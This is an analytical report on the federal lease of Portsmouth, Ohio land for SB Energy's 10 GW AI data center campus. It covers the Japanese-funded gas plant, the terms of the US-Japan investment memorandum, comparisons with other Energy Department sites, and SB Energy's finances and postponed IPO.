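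Before the project was public, people in the cleanup industry heard rumors at a mid-March conference in Phoenix that Energy Secretary Wright would announce a data center at Portsmouth, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Tim Walsh, who runs the Energy Department's cleanup program, said at the conference that natural gas would be the first power source for some data centers at the department's nuclear sites.

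The department almost certainly did not hold an open competition for Portsmouth, and Trump's order did not require one. When the department announced developers for Paducah and Savannah River, it named the solicitations they had won. Its March announcement about Portsmouth refers only to a "unique public-private partnership" with SoftBank and AEP Ohio. Any company could have responded to the April 2025 request for information, and the department may have talked to several in private, but neither would amount to a competition with published terms and a deadline.

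The Department of Energy has not publicly explained why it chose SB Energy or why Portsmouth overtook the other sites. The most likely reason is the trade deal with Japan. The department acknowledged in March that parts of the project came from that agreement, and the Commerce Department had a role in both the Japanese investments and the allocation of federal land. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, had $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for the gas plant, which an ordinary bidder could not have offered.

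The site also had the advantage of local support. Local organizations had been planning for new industry there for years. In the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 26-01* (2026), the citizens' advisory board at Portsmouth listed the lease or transfer of land for development among its long-standing priorities. The board had been asking for this long before SB Energy arrived, so local support does not explain the timing.

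### The four chosen sites in late 2026

Two of the four sites now have a developer. The department has turned down the offers for Oak Ridge, at least for now, and the outcome at Idaho is unclear.

| Site | Developer | Data center | Power | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (not one of the four) | SB Energy | 10 GW | 10 GW planned, 9.2 GW of it gas | 189 acres under lease, most of the campus on private land |
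| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | 2 GW gas, up to 2.6 GW batteries | Developers chosen, power agreement needs state approval |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW, gas first and nuclear later | Chosen to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | Not set | Preference for nuclear, geothermal and storage | Unclear after the 2025 competition |

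The closest comparison is Paducah, another former gaseous diffusion plant managed by the same Energy Department office. The department had tentatively identified 785 acres there for lease, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 6*. It invited companies to build and power data centers on the site in *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). Nine months later, it selected the investment firm Brookfield for the data center and the power company NextEra for the energy infrastructure.

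The partners expect to spend more than $100 billion of private money and finish in 2031. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) also presents Portsmouth as the model for Paducah, although the two developers got their sites in different ways. Politicians could still lobby for a project in an open competition. Kentucky congressman Andy Barr said in the same announcement that he had "personally advocated" for the project with Wright.

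At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the engineering contractor Amentum in July after a competitive call for proposals. The agency had offered ten tracts totaling more than 3,100 acres, ExecutiveGov reported. Amentum has won only the right to negotiate, and a final lease still depends on those talks and on federal approvals, according to the NNSA (2026).

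Oak Ridge lost its place partly because of Portsmouth. Companies had submitted proposals by the December deadline, and the department had planned to choose among them in the first half of 2026. In August, department spokesman Ben Williams told Pounds that it was turning them down for now. Pounds wrote in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department would focus instead on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. Williams gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. The department apparently never held a public competition for the Portsmouth site, as it had for Oak Ridge.

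The department reported in April that SB Energy's subsidiary already held a lease at Portsmouth. If the department still had a lease there to complete and sign in August, as Pounds's account implies, it may have been negotiating over more land or a later phase of the same lease.

Idaho has by far the most land, about 44,000 acres. In *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, the department gave priority to applicants who would combine data centers with new kinds of energy generation and storage, such as advanced reactors and enhanced geothermal systems. The department had expected to announce its choice on 19 December 2025.

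The program has moved toward gas since it began. The department used nuclear power as its example when it published its list of 16 sites, and in December 2025 it still described Paducah as a project with advanced reactors. The plan it accepted there seven months later uses gas and batteries. At Savannah River, nuclear power comes second. Gas suits developers who want electricity in the next few years, since most advanced reactor designs have not yet operated commercially.

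Portsmouth's 10 GW is more than three and a half times the combined size of the Paducah and Savannah River projects, yet the federal land under lease is smaller than the area on offer at any of the four chosen sites. A project this large is possible there only because SB Energy has so much private land next door. Planned generation at Paducah and Savannah River exceeds what the data centers could draw, while the headline figures for generation and demand at Portsmouth are equal. Portsmouth would therefore have surplus power only when the campus was using less than its maximum.

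### The case for federal land

The government already owns these sites, and many have been industrial for decades. They have roads, water supplies and high-voltage lines, and a developer can deal with one landowner instead of dozens. Nearby communities lost jobs when the old plants closed, and new tenants can bring some back. The department expects 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah. Wright and other officials also argue that the United States needs more computing capacity and electricity to stay ahead in AI, and that using federal land is a quick way to get both.

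At Portsmouth, the argument is strongest for the first phase, which can run largely on the existing network. The later phases need new power plants and lines, as they would almost anywhere. Most of the data center buildings would also be on private land, so only a small part of the project benefits from reusing an industrial site.

The program has moved more slowly than the department hoped. OpenAI expects the first capacity at Portsmouth in 2028 instead of 2027, the original target, and Portsmouth is ahead of the other sites.

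### Competition, cleanup and the public's return

Without competing offers, the public has little basis for judging whether SB Energy got the land on good terms. Bill Fehrman, chief executive of AEP, which stands to benefit from the deal, came closest to defending it. He said in the March announcement that an investment like this would not be possible without the partnership between the government, SoftBank and AEP. That may be true of a project this large with Japanese financing, but the Paducah competition attracted a $100 billion proposal in less than a year. A similar process at Portsmouth would at least have shown what else was available.

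The effect on the cleanup is harder to predict. The advisory board has asked the department to prepare to change its cleanup plan to fit the redevelopment. That could release usable land sooner, but crews could also end up prioritizing areas by a tenant's schedule rather than by level of hazard. The department says it may reorder the work but will still do all of it.

New buildings could also make it harder to reach contamination that crews discover later. The lease addresses this by requiring a "substantially complete" environmental assessment of the 189 acres. The problem will last longer at Paducah, where the department expects the cleanup to continue until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026).

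The department has not said in its announcements how much rent the public will receive for the Portsmouth land. Biden's order would have required fair market value, while the Hall Amendment allows less. The department cites wider benefits, including jobs, surplus electricity and SB Energy's contribution to the cleanup. That contribution could be worth far more than the rent on 189 acres, but the two cannot be compared without an amount for it.

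In the fall of 2025, Rob Seifert, who directs infrastructure policy for the cleanup program, said the Energy Department had not decided whether to lease or transfer land for data center projects, according to ExchangeMonitor. The department chose a lease at Portsmouth, which kept the land off the tax rolls.

Building on federal land can also limit local control. The Trump administration is using federal land partly to get past growing opposition to data centers, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). In its Oak Ridge request for proposals, the department told developers that local zoning does not apply to federal property there, although it would coordinate with local governments. Days before the March ceremony, a group of rural Ohio residents filed a petition for a statewide vote on a state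 constitutional amendment banning very large data centers, CBS News reported.

SB Energy has less protection from such opposition at Portsmouth than it would on an entirely federal site, because it needs state permits and an agreement with the county for its buildings on private land.

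## How Japanese money is to pay for the power plant

The $33.3 billion for the gas plant comes from a trade deal that Japan and the United States reached in July 2025. President Trump had threatened a 25 percent tariff on most Japanese goods, and the two countries settled on 15 percent in exchange for Japan's pledge of $550 billion to fund projects in the United States. On 4 September, Lutnick and Japan's chief trade negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* with the detailed terms.

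Under these terms, Japan's government pays for projects that the US president picks. Mireya Solís of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, knew of no precedent for such an arrangement, according to Inside Climate News' *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*.

### From proposal to payment

A project goes through five steps:

1. An investment committee, chaired by the US Commerce Secretary, considers possible projects. It consults a second committee with members from both countries, which can raise legal and strategic concerns.
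2. The investment committee recommends projects to the president, who makes the choice.
3. The United States informs Japan and asks for the money on a date at least 45 business days later.
4. Japan pays in dollars into an account that the US Investment Accelerator, an office of the Commerce Department, has specified.
5. The United States sets up a separate company for the project, known as a special purpose vehicle. The US government or someone it appoints runs this company.

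The period for making investments ends on 19 January 2029, the last full day of Trump's term.

The United States also agreed, "where feasible", to arrange leases of federal land for the projects, supply them with water and power, and look for customers. It intends to speed up their permits as well. The two governments made this agreement two months before the Energy Department proposed to lease out the 189 acres at Portsmouth. This timing supports the view that the trade deal put that site ahead of the others.

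Japan may refuse to fund any project, but it would then receive less of the income from its other investments, and the president could impose new tariffs on Japanese goods at a rate of his choosing. Lutnick said the day after the signing that tariffs would go "back up" if Japan did not keep to the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025).

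The United States "does not intend" to raise the agreed tariffs as long as Japan pays. The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, so neither country could enforce it in court, and either can end it by written notice.

### How the two countries would split the income

The United States and Japan split a project's earnings after costs equally until each has received an agreed amount. After that, the United States gets 90 percent and Japan gets 10 percent.

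The memorandum's appendix defines the agreed amount much like a yearly loan payment. It consists of interest on the money Japan has not yet recovered, an equal yearly installment of the original investment, and anything still unpaid from earlier years. The installments are spread over the project's expected life or 20 years, whichever is shorter. The interest rate is a standard dollar benchmark plus a margin, which cannot exceed the recent average on long-term loans from Japan's public lender and on bank loans with Japanese state guarantees.

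Here is an example with invented numbers. Japan invests $10 billion at 5 percent interest in a plant that will run for at least 20 years. In the first year, Japan is due $500 million in interest and $500 million of its original investment, or $1 billion in total.

| Invented first-year case | Income to divide | To the United States | To Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | $3.0 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
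| Poor year | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Good year, but Japan has refused to fund another project | $3.0 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.7 billion |

In the good year, the countries share the first $2 billion equally. The United States gets $900 million of the last $1 billion, and Japan gets $100 million. In the poor year, Japan is $200 million short, and the shortfall carries over to the next year. If Japan has refused to fund another project, it loses its claim to interest, so the equal split stops once each side has received $500 million. That penalty lasts until the extra income to the United States equals the sum Japan refused to pay.

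Because the United States takes half from the first dollar, the plant has to earn $2 billion before Japan gets its full $1 billion. On the same terms, Japan would be due about $3.3 billion in the Ohio plant's first full year, so the plant would have to earn about $6.7 billion after fuel and other costs. That would be about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour if the plant ran at full power all year, or nearly 14 cents at 60 percent of full power. Both figures are high for wholesale electricity, so Japan could easily fall behind schedule in recovering its money.

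### Why the St. Louis Fed compared it to a loan

In the St. Louis Fed's *Analyzing Japan's $550 Billion Pledge to Invest in the U.S.* (2025), YiLi Chien and Masataka Mori likened the arrangement to a loan because Japan would not become a shareholder in the projects, it would get its money back with interest, and the United States would choose and manage the investments. They called it low-cost but risky, because Japan would probably have to write off whatever a project failed to repay. Unlike an ordinary lender, Japan would still receive its 10 percent after repayment.

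Chien and Mori also estimated what the deal would cost Japan. They assumed that the projects would earn 10 percent a year for 30 years and then nothing, and they discounted future income at 5 percent a year, roughly the yield on long-term US government bonds. Each dollar Japan invested would then be worth 65 to 77 cents, depending on the interest rate in the formula. If the Ohio plant performed this way, Japan would lose $7.7 billion to $11.6 billion of its $33.3 billion in present value.

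To break even, Japan would need projects that earned at least 13 percent a year. Chien and Mori doubted that governments could find many, since private investors would probably have taken them already.

They assumed that the 90 percent share would start only after Japan had recovered its whole investment with interest. The yearly formula in the appendix seems to let the share start in any year when earnings are high enough, as in the example above. The difference does not affect their estimate, because projects earning 10 percent would never have such a year.

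Their calculation probably understates the risk, as they acknowledged, because a new power plant is a riskier investment than a government bond. It also leaves out the lower tariffs Japan gets in return. These are worth a great deal to its exporters, so a loss on the investments would not by itself make the deal bad for Japan.

### The lenders and insurers in Japan

Most of the money will come from loans. The main public lender is the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state-owned bank that supports Japanese business abroad. A second public body, Nippon Export and Investment Insurance (NEXI), insures commercial banks against losses on their share of the loans.

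JBIC traditionally concentrated on developing countries. In September 2025 the Japanese government widened the bank's mandate to let it finance the American projects, and in October JBIC set up a special lending facility that runs until March 2029, according to IFR's *Lenders eye Japan’s US investments*. JBIC is to provide about a third of the loans. Its share for Ohio would be around $11 billion, more than the $9.4 billion of new commitments it made worldwide in the year to March 2025.

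Three commercial banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, agreed to lend the other two-thirds of the initial amount. The money passes through Japan Invest 3 LLC, a US company in which JBIC has invested. JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026) describes the loan as the funds this company needs to invest in the Ohio project. If the plant earned too little to repay the loan, much of the loss would fall on the Japanese public, directly through JBIC and indirectly through NEXI.

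The commercial banks have been reluctant to lend because their deposits are mostly in yen, and borrowing dollars for decades is expensive even with a government guarantee. The banks warned Tokyo that these loans would limit their other lending, according to a Reuters report relayed in FX168财经报社's *美日传大消息！路透：摩根大通等银行拟助力日本5500亿美元对美投资融资* (2026).

Japan therefore turned to American banks. In August, Citibank and JPMorgan Chase joined JBIC in lending $4.61 billion for gas plants in Pennsylvania and Texas, according to Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* (2026). This means part of the Japanese funding for the wider program is coming from the United States.

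### Who would own and run the plant, and who would buy its power

The US government would own the plant. SoftBank spokesperson Jessica Ryan confirmed that Japan was investing and that the United States would build and own the infrastructure, according to a Cleveland.com article cited by Switchgear Magazine (2026). SB Energy would operate the plant, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Trump Announces Largest-Ever U.S. Gas-Fired Plant Coming to Ohio* (2026).

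The memorandum is consistent with this but also allows other arrangements. The government would manage the project's special purpose vehicle, which could own the turbines itself or hold a stake in another company that does. It is also unclear whether the government may take ownership interests in such deals without approval from Congress, a question raised in *American Affairs*. The US share of the income would go to the Treasury, and Congress would still have to approve how it is spent, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

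The plant had no confirmed buyer for its power when the first loans went out. In May 2026, the customers for all three of the first Japanese-funded projects were still undecided or in negotiations, according to *〈危ない対米投融資〉環境デューデリジェンス未了で走り出した国策融資の盲点､｢民間スポンサー｣の参画が今後の焦点に* (北山, 2026), an article in the business magazine Toyo Keizai. OpenAI has since agreed to lease the computing capacity at the campus, which makes demand for the electricity more likely, though the lease is not a contract to buy the plant's output.

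The price in any such contract will largely determine whether Japan recovers its money. If the campus buys the power, SB Energy will be on both sides of the sale, as operator of the plant and owner of the data center. A low price would reduce the data center's costs and leave less income for the two governments to share.

### How much money Japan has provided

JBIC and the commercial banks signed the first loan for Ohio, worth about $1.9 billion, on 17 April 2026. JBIC's share was $630 million, and the lenders made a first payment in late April. An Energy Department spokesperson was probably referring to this when telling Inside Climate News that the first portion of the Japanese funding was in hand.

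By the end of September, the lenders had agreed to provide $5.917 billion for the plant. This figure comes from a Japanese Finance Ministry paper of 28 October, which *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％* (春夏冬, 2026) described in detail. The figure covers signed loan agreements, so the lenders may have paid out less.

The plant therefore had firm commitments for about 18 percent of the $33.3 billion. The full amount had been announced but not fully committed when Inside Climate News wrote in the spring that the plant "already has full funding". The lenders have been approving money in stages as the work advances. To supply the rest by January 2029, they would have to commit about $1 billion a month, close to their average between mid-April and the end of September.

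The Ohio project is ahead of most of the program, with more than half of the $10.97 billion in loans that the lenders had agreed to make for all the projects. The seven projects announced so far could cost about $130 billion, so lenders had committed only 8.4 percent of that. The ministry said lending had not progressed as expected and asked whether JBIC should lower its plans for the next fiscal year.

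A shortage of money does not seem to be the main cause of the delay. JBIC may lend up to 11 times its capital, or about 40 trillion yen, and expects to have about 8 trillion yen of that left in March 2027. It has asked the government for another 378 billion yen in capital to support further lending. The ministry replied that JBIC had not yet adequately explained why it needed the money, and noted that some projects had no loan agreement or were still changing their plans.

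### Lending before the usual checks

Banks normally spend 12 to 18 months examining the construction plan, likely income and environmental effects of such a project before they lend. For the first three projects, they had about two months. Bank officials told Toyo Keizai that they had to put the political timetable ahead of the scrutiny, reversing the normal order of work.

Under the memorandum, the United States cannot ask for the money in less than 45 business days, but it can allow more time. The banks treated this minimum as a deadline. The rush was therefore a political choice, and the two governments could avoid similar haste with later projects.

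The lenders committed money before anyone had decided where the turbines would stand. JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026), published six weeks after the loan agreement, states that the documents for an environmental review did not exist when the bank had to decide on the loan. JBIC approved the funding on condition that it would do the review afterward. The developer had not yet obtained the permits covering air pollution, bodies of water and endangered species.

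Japanese law allows JBIC to lend only when it considers repayment certain, and the memorandum does not override either country's laws. The Finance Ministry believes this protects the public. It is hard to see how JBIC could have been certain about a plant with no confirmed site or customers. In October, Nobuyoshi Yamori, a member of the ministry's advisory panel, asked for a specific explanation of how JBIC judged that the projects met the rule and what would happen if they did not go as planned.

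### Will Japan pay the rest?

Japan has strong reasons to continue. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korea for failing to carry out its own trade deal, although he later withdrew the threat. By July the Japanese government was eager to show that it was carrying out its deal. Japan also depends on the United States for its defense. Some Japanese companies hope to supply equipment for the Ohio plant, and the memorandum favors Japanese suppliers over comparable foreign ones.

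The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research group, questioned in January whether countries would fully carry out pledges they had made under pressure from Trump. Gregory Auclair, a co-author of its report, was more confident about Japan than about some other countries because Japan's payments are due before Trump leaves office. He also thought Japan would never have joined the Ohio project without American pressure, since Japanese taxpayers do not benefit from the plant.

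That pressure weakened in February. Three days after the administration announced the plant, the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs that Trump had imposed on individual countries under emergency powers. Trump responded with a 10 percent tariff on most imports, and his trade representative opened investigations into Japan and other countries, which could lead to new tariffs. Canary Media's *Trump Deal for a $33B Gas Megaplant in Ohio Faces Huge Hurdles* said further rulings against the administration might lead SoftBank and SB Energy to back out.

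The ruling has not stopped the funding so far. The lenders signed the first Ohio loan two months after the ruling and more than tripled their commitments by the end of September. Japan evidently still thinks the United States could find other ways to raise tariffs, or values the relationship enough to pay anyway.

The change of administration in January 2029 is a bigger risk. Auclair said "all bets are off" once another president takes over. Ric O'Connell, who directs the electricity research group GridLab, expects the government to shrink the plant drastically or cancel it as soon as Trump leaves.

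A new president would have little reason to close a finished plant that was earning money for the Treasury, but a half-built one would be easier to abandon, because most of the money already spent would be Japan's. The memorandum offers little protection in that case, since it only requires the two governments to "consult amicably" about existing investments if the United States ends the agreement.

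## SoftBank and SB Energy as developer

The Japanese loans cover only the power plant. SB Energy has to raise the money for the data centers, which will cost several times as much. It had never run a data center when it took on the project. In September 2026 the company filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public for the first time. The filing describes its finances, its contracts and the main risks to its business.

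### From solar farms to data centers

SB Energy began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer. In June 2026 it had about 2.2 GW of solar farms and batteries running in California and Texas, according to the trade publication Latitude Media (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that its projects include a 900 MW solar farm in Texas for Google. SB Energy turned to AI in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a company that builds and runs data centers.

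Some of SB Energy's experience as a solar developer is relevant here, because solar projects also require finding land, getting permits, connecting to the grid and borrowing money against long-term contracts. But the company is very small for what it plans to do. Renaissance Capital, which researches share offerings, lists it as having 223 employees.

By November 2026, SB Energy had contracts for data centers with 8.8 gigawatts of IT capacity at three sites, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the latest version of the registration statement.

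| Site | Computing capacity | Tenant | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, in Austin, Texas | 50 MW | SoftBank | Under construction |
| Milam County, Texas | 753 MW | OpenAI | Under construction |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | 8,000 MW | OpenAI | Contracted, construction not started |

The Ohio campus makes up 91 percent of this capacity, and OpenAI is the tenant for all but 50 MW.

The Milam County project may have shrunk. In January, OpenAI described it as a 1.2 GW site, but a web page from SB Energy now lists its total capacity as about 750 MW. Cooling and other overhead could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. On the same page, SB Energy says it expects to deliver "multi-gigawatts" of data centers by 2027, which is hard to reconcile with the registration statement. That filing lists only 0.8 IT-GW under construction.

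Cosmos, on a former 3M research campus that had been empty since 2019, is the site SB Energy expects to open first. The company expects its first rent from a data center late in 2026. Around the time of the SEC filing, a spokesperson said the site "still remains planned as an R&D Center" and that the company's application to the city was for offices and labs, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). But the law firm Milbank (2026) had announced in May that an SB Energy subsidiary had borrowed $999 million to build a data center there. The site could have both an R&D center and a data center, but SB Energy gave investors much more information than it gave the neighbors.

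### What each company has taken on

SB Energy will build, own and operate the Ohio data center, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). The company will provide the buildings, the power and cooling equipment and the racks. Tenants supply the servers and chips, so OpenAI will have to finance what is probably the most expensive part of the campus.

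Earlier accounts put SB Energy in charge of the gas plant, but in its September registration statement the company told investors that "we do not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities". Another SoftBank affiliate, which is not a subsidiary of SB Energy, is developing them. Latitude Media called the company's wording on this subject deliberately vague. SB Energy wrote that it was investing in the early development of large gas plants for its data centers, but did not connect those investments to Ohio.

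SB Energy also told investors that the plant had no financing yet, although the Japanese lenders had already signed their first loan.

This separation protects SB Energy's shareholders from cost overruns at the plant. It also means that any conflict of interest in the sale of the plant's power would lie with SoftBank rather than SB Energy. However, SB Energy's largest project depends on a power source the company does not control. Latitude Media thought it unlikely that PJM's existing power plants could supply the whole campus, because the region is already short of capacity.

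SoftBank's own commitments are less specific. In March the Department of Energy named SoftBank and SB Energy as the companies planning the 10 GW of new generation. SoftBank also organized the Portsmouth Consortium, the 21 companies that declared their interest the day after the announcement. They include the Japanese manufacturers Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba, the American construction company Bechtel, and the banks JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Sumitomo Mitsui, according to Particle News' *SoftBank’s SB Energy to Build 10GW AI Campus at Ohio DOE Site*.

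A declaration of interest does not oblige a company to supply equipment or money, but some members have since taken on specific roles. Sumitomo Mitsui is one of the lenders for the gas plant, and JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs are helping to manage SB Energy's share sale.

### What the campus would cost

The published cost estimates range from $10 billion to $1.5 trillion, mainly because they cover different things.

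| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | SB Energy's investment in the first 800 MW | WYSO, March 2026 |
| $173 billion | SB Energy's data centers at all three sites, over about six years | Quartr, November 2026 |
| About $157 billion | The Ohio campus, if it costs as much per IT-GW as the average for the three sites | Calculated from Quartr's figures |
| $500 billion | Masayoshi Son's figure for the initial investment, including money from outside investors | Jiji Press, March 2026 |
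| $1.5 trillion | Son's figure for the total | Jiji Press, March 2026 |

The $173 billion figure is the most useful of these, because SB Energy gave it in a legal document for investors. It works out to nearly $20 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. The Austin loan, $999 million for 50 MW, implies a similar rate. At that rate, the first phase in Ohio would cost $13 billion to $16 billion, depending on whether the 800 MW includes cooling and other overhead. That is well above the $10 billion SB Energy gave in March.

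Servers and chips probably account for most of the gap between $157 billion and Son's $500 billion. If Son meant the whole 10 GW campus, the first 800 MW would cost about $40 billion, including chips.

The $1.5 trillion may include replacing the chips as they become outdated. If one full set cost about $340 billion, four sets over a 20-year lease, plus the buildings, would cost roughly $1.5 trillion. This is only a guess at how Son arrived at the number.

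None of these amounts appears to include the $33.3 billion for gas plants, except possibly Son's.

### Investments by SoftBank, OpenAI and NVIDIA

In January 2026 SoftBank and OpenAI each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy. They did not disclose the valuation, according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy*. The investment firm Ares put in another $800 million, Hoodline (2026) reported, in exchange for redeemable preferred equity, which are shares that rank ahead of ordinary ones and come with terms for buying them back. In all, SB Energy raised more than $1.8 billion in about a year.

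SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, to secure it as the main tenant in Milam County. The warrants were worth $3.6 billion in January, about seven times the cash OpenAI had invested, and $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026).

SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent and will subtract their cost from its lease revenue over the years. The warrants give OpenAI a reason to want SB Energy to succeed. They also make the rent in the Texas contract higher than what OpenAI effectively pays.

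NVIDIA has promised to buy $1.5 billion of non-voting shares at the same price the public will pay. It probably will not pay for them until the public sale, because their price depends on the public share price. By November the registration statement also included a second $1.5 billion from NVIDIA through a prepaid forward, in which the buyer pays in advance for shares it will receive later.

NVIDIA will exclusively supply the campus's computing systems. Part of its investment could therefore return to it as sales, if the money helps SB Energy finish buildings that OpenAI then fills with NVIDIA chips.

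### Large contracts and little revenue

SB Energy still earns almost all its money from solar farms and batteries. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $138.7 million, up 66 percent from a year earlier, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). But revenue for the first nine months was $177.1 million, so the third quarter brought in only about $38 million, less than half as much as the same quarter of 2025.

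Reuters reported that SB Energy had a net loss of $3.21 billion for the first half. Quartr's summary gives a smaller loss of $1.91 billion for the first nine months, but it counts only the part attributable to equity holders, so the two figures are not comparable. Most of the nine-month loss was noncash, including $1.2 billion from a rise in the value of the company's warrants and $594 million for shares it gave to employees. Excluding specified noncash items such as these, the loss was $117 million.

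The company's cash is a more serious problem. At the end of September it had $997 million that it could spend freely and $1.16 billion reserved for specific purposes. It owed $4.6 billion, including $1.2 billion due within a year.

SB Energy expects its contracts to bring in $439 billion. Data center leases account for $430 billion of this, most of it from Ohio. The leases run for 15 to 20 years from the day each data center opens. Only about a tenth of that money will arrive in the next six years, according to a Reuters Breakingviews analysis carried by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026). In that period, SB Energy would collect around $43 billion in rent while spending $173 billion on construction. It has to borrow the remaining $130 billion or raise it from investors.

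Whether the leases would then be profitable depends heavily on the interest rate. Spread evenly over 20 years, $430 billion comes to $21.5 billion a year. Paying back $173 billion over the same period would take about $15 billion a year at 6 percent interest, and about $20 billion at 9.75 percent, the rate SoftBank agreed to pay on some of its dollar bonds in September. The higher rate would leave only about $1.5 billion a year for running the data centers. This rough calculation ignores interest during construction and whatever the buildings are worth after the leases end.

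### The risks SB Energy named

US law requires a company selling shares to warn buyers of the risks, and lawyers tend to list every one they can think of. Many of SB Energy's warnings are routine in this way. It wrote that "there can be no assurance" that its projects will be finished on time "or at all". It also mentioned the long wait for power equipment and growing opposition to data centers.

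Other risks are specific to this company, which called itself "substantially dependent on OpenAI". It said that it had no data center in operation and that construction of the Ohio campus had not begun. It still said so in the November version, eight months after the groundbreaking ceremony.

The dependence on OpenAI weakens one of the main arguments for buying the shares. Samuel Kerr, who covers share sales at the financial news service Mergermarket, told Reuters that SB Energy lets investors profit from the growth of AI without guessing which of the large companies will win. That would be true if SB Energy had many tenants, but OpenAI is to pay nearly all of the rent, so anyone who buys the shares is betting on OpenAI in particular.

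### The postponed share sale

SB Energy announced in May that it would file a confidential draft for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The plan took advantage of investors' demand for companies that build power infrastructure for AI, as described in Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). The company published the registration statement on 1 September and applied to list on Nasdaq under the symbol SBE. It hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion, partly for the Ohio campus, and the banks valued the company at about $60 billion.

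The sale could have taken place that month, but SB Energy postponed it after investors balked, according to a New York Times report cited by Goswami (2026), in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that SB Energy was preparing to present the offering to investors as soon as the SEC finished its review, according to a Korean summary by 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼*. Both reports may be right, since the company could have abandoned a September sale while continuing with the paperwork.

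On 22 October, SB Energy was considering waiting until December or the following year to go public, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Executives were waiting for the IPO of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, which they expected in November. If Anthropic's shares did well, SB Energy might go ahead in December.

Investors objected mainly to the price. The $60 billion valuation is more than 200 times SB Energy's annual revenue, and they did not want to pay that much for rent that will not start in Ohio until 2028. The comparison is a little unfair, as 金融界 noted, because the revenue comes from solar farms and the valuation is based on data centers. Still, investors had no results from a working data center by which to judge the forecasts.

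Investors were also turning against companies like SB Energy. On the day of The Information's report, an index of chip stocks fell 6.7 percent, to more than 26 percent below its June high. Bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, were yielding nearly 16 percent, a sign that lenders saw a substantial risk of default. Firmus, an Australian competitor, had withdrawn its own IPO earlier that month. Interest rates on US government debt had been at their highest since 2002, and higher rates make income in the distant future worth less today.

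On 19 November, SB Energy filed an amended registration statement for the share sale that included financial results through September. It had not yet sold any shares to the public.

Postponing the IPO does not by itself stop the project. Even $7 billion from the IPO would cover only 4 percent of the $176 billion that SB Energy plans to spend on data centers and power projects. But lenders usually want a developer to invest some of its own money first. The IPO and NVIDIA's $3 billion would together bring in $8 billion to $10 billion, enough for a large part of the first phase in Ohio. Without that money, SB Energy has less than $1 billion in free cash, and it also has to finish the data centers in Texas.

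### Whether SoftBank can carry the project

If public investors will not provide the money, SB Energy's most obvious source is its parent, SoftBank, which has financial problems of its own. SoftBank's shares had lost about half their value between June and late October, and the price of insurance against a SoftBank default had been close to a four-year high. In September it issued foreign-currency bonds worth about $11.1 billion, including dollar bonds at 9.75 percent, mainly to pay for its investment in OpenAI.

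The best reason to think SoftBank is overextended is that it owns part of OpenAI and also controls SB Energy, which is building OpenAI's data centers. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, SoftBank's stake in OpenAI would lose value just as SB Energy needed help.

One reason to think SoftBank can manage the project is that it has to pay little of the total itself. Japan's lenders are financing the gas plant, and OpenAI is responsible for the chips. SB Energy can borrow against OpenAI's leases, with NVIDIA guaranteeing up to $105 billion of value for about half the campus. Rooprai and Bautzer, in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, described this as one of NVIDIA's largest commitments to financing infrastructure. The guarantee should let SB Energy borrow at a lower rate than its own finances would justify, though it is not cash and does not cover the whole cost.

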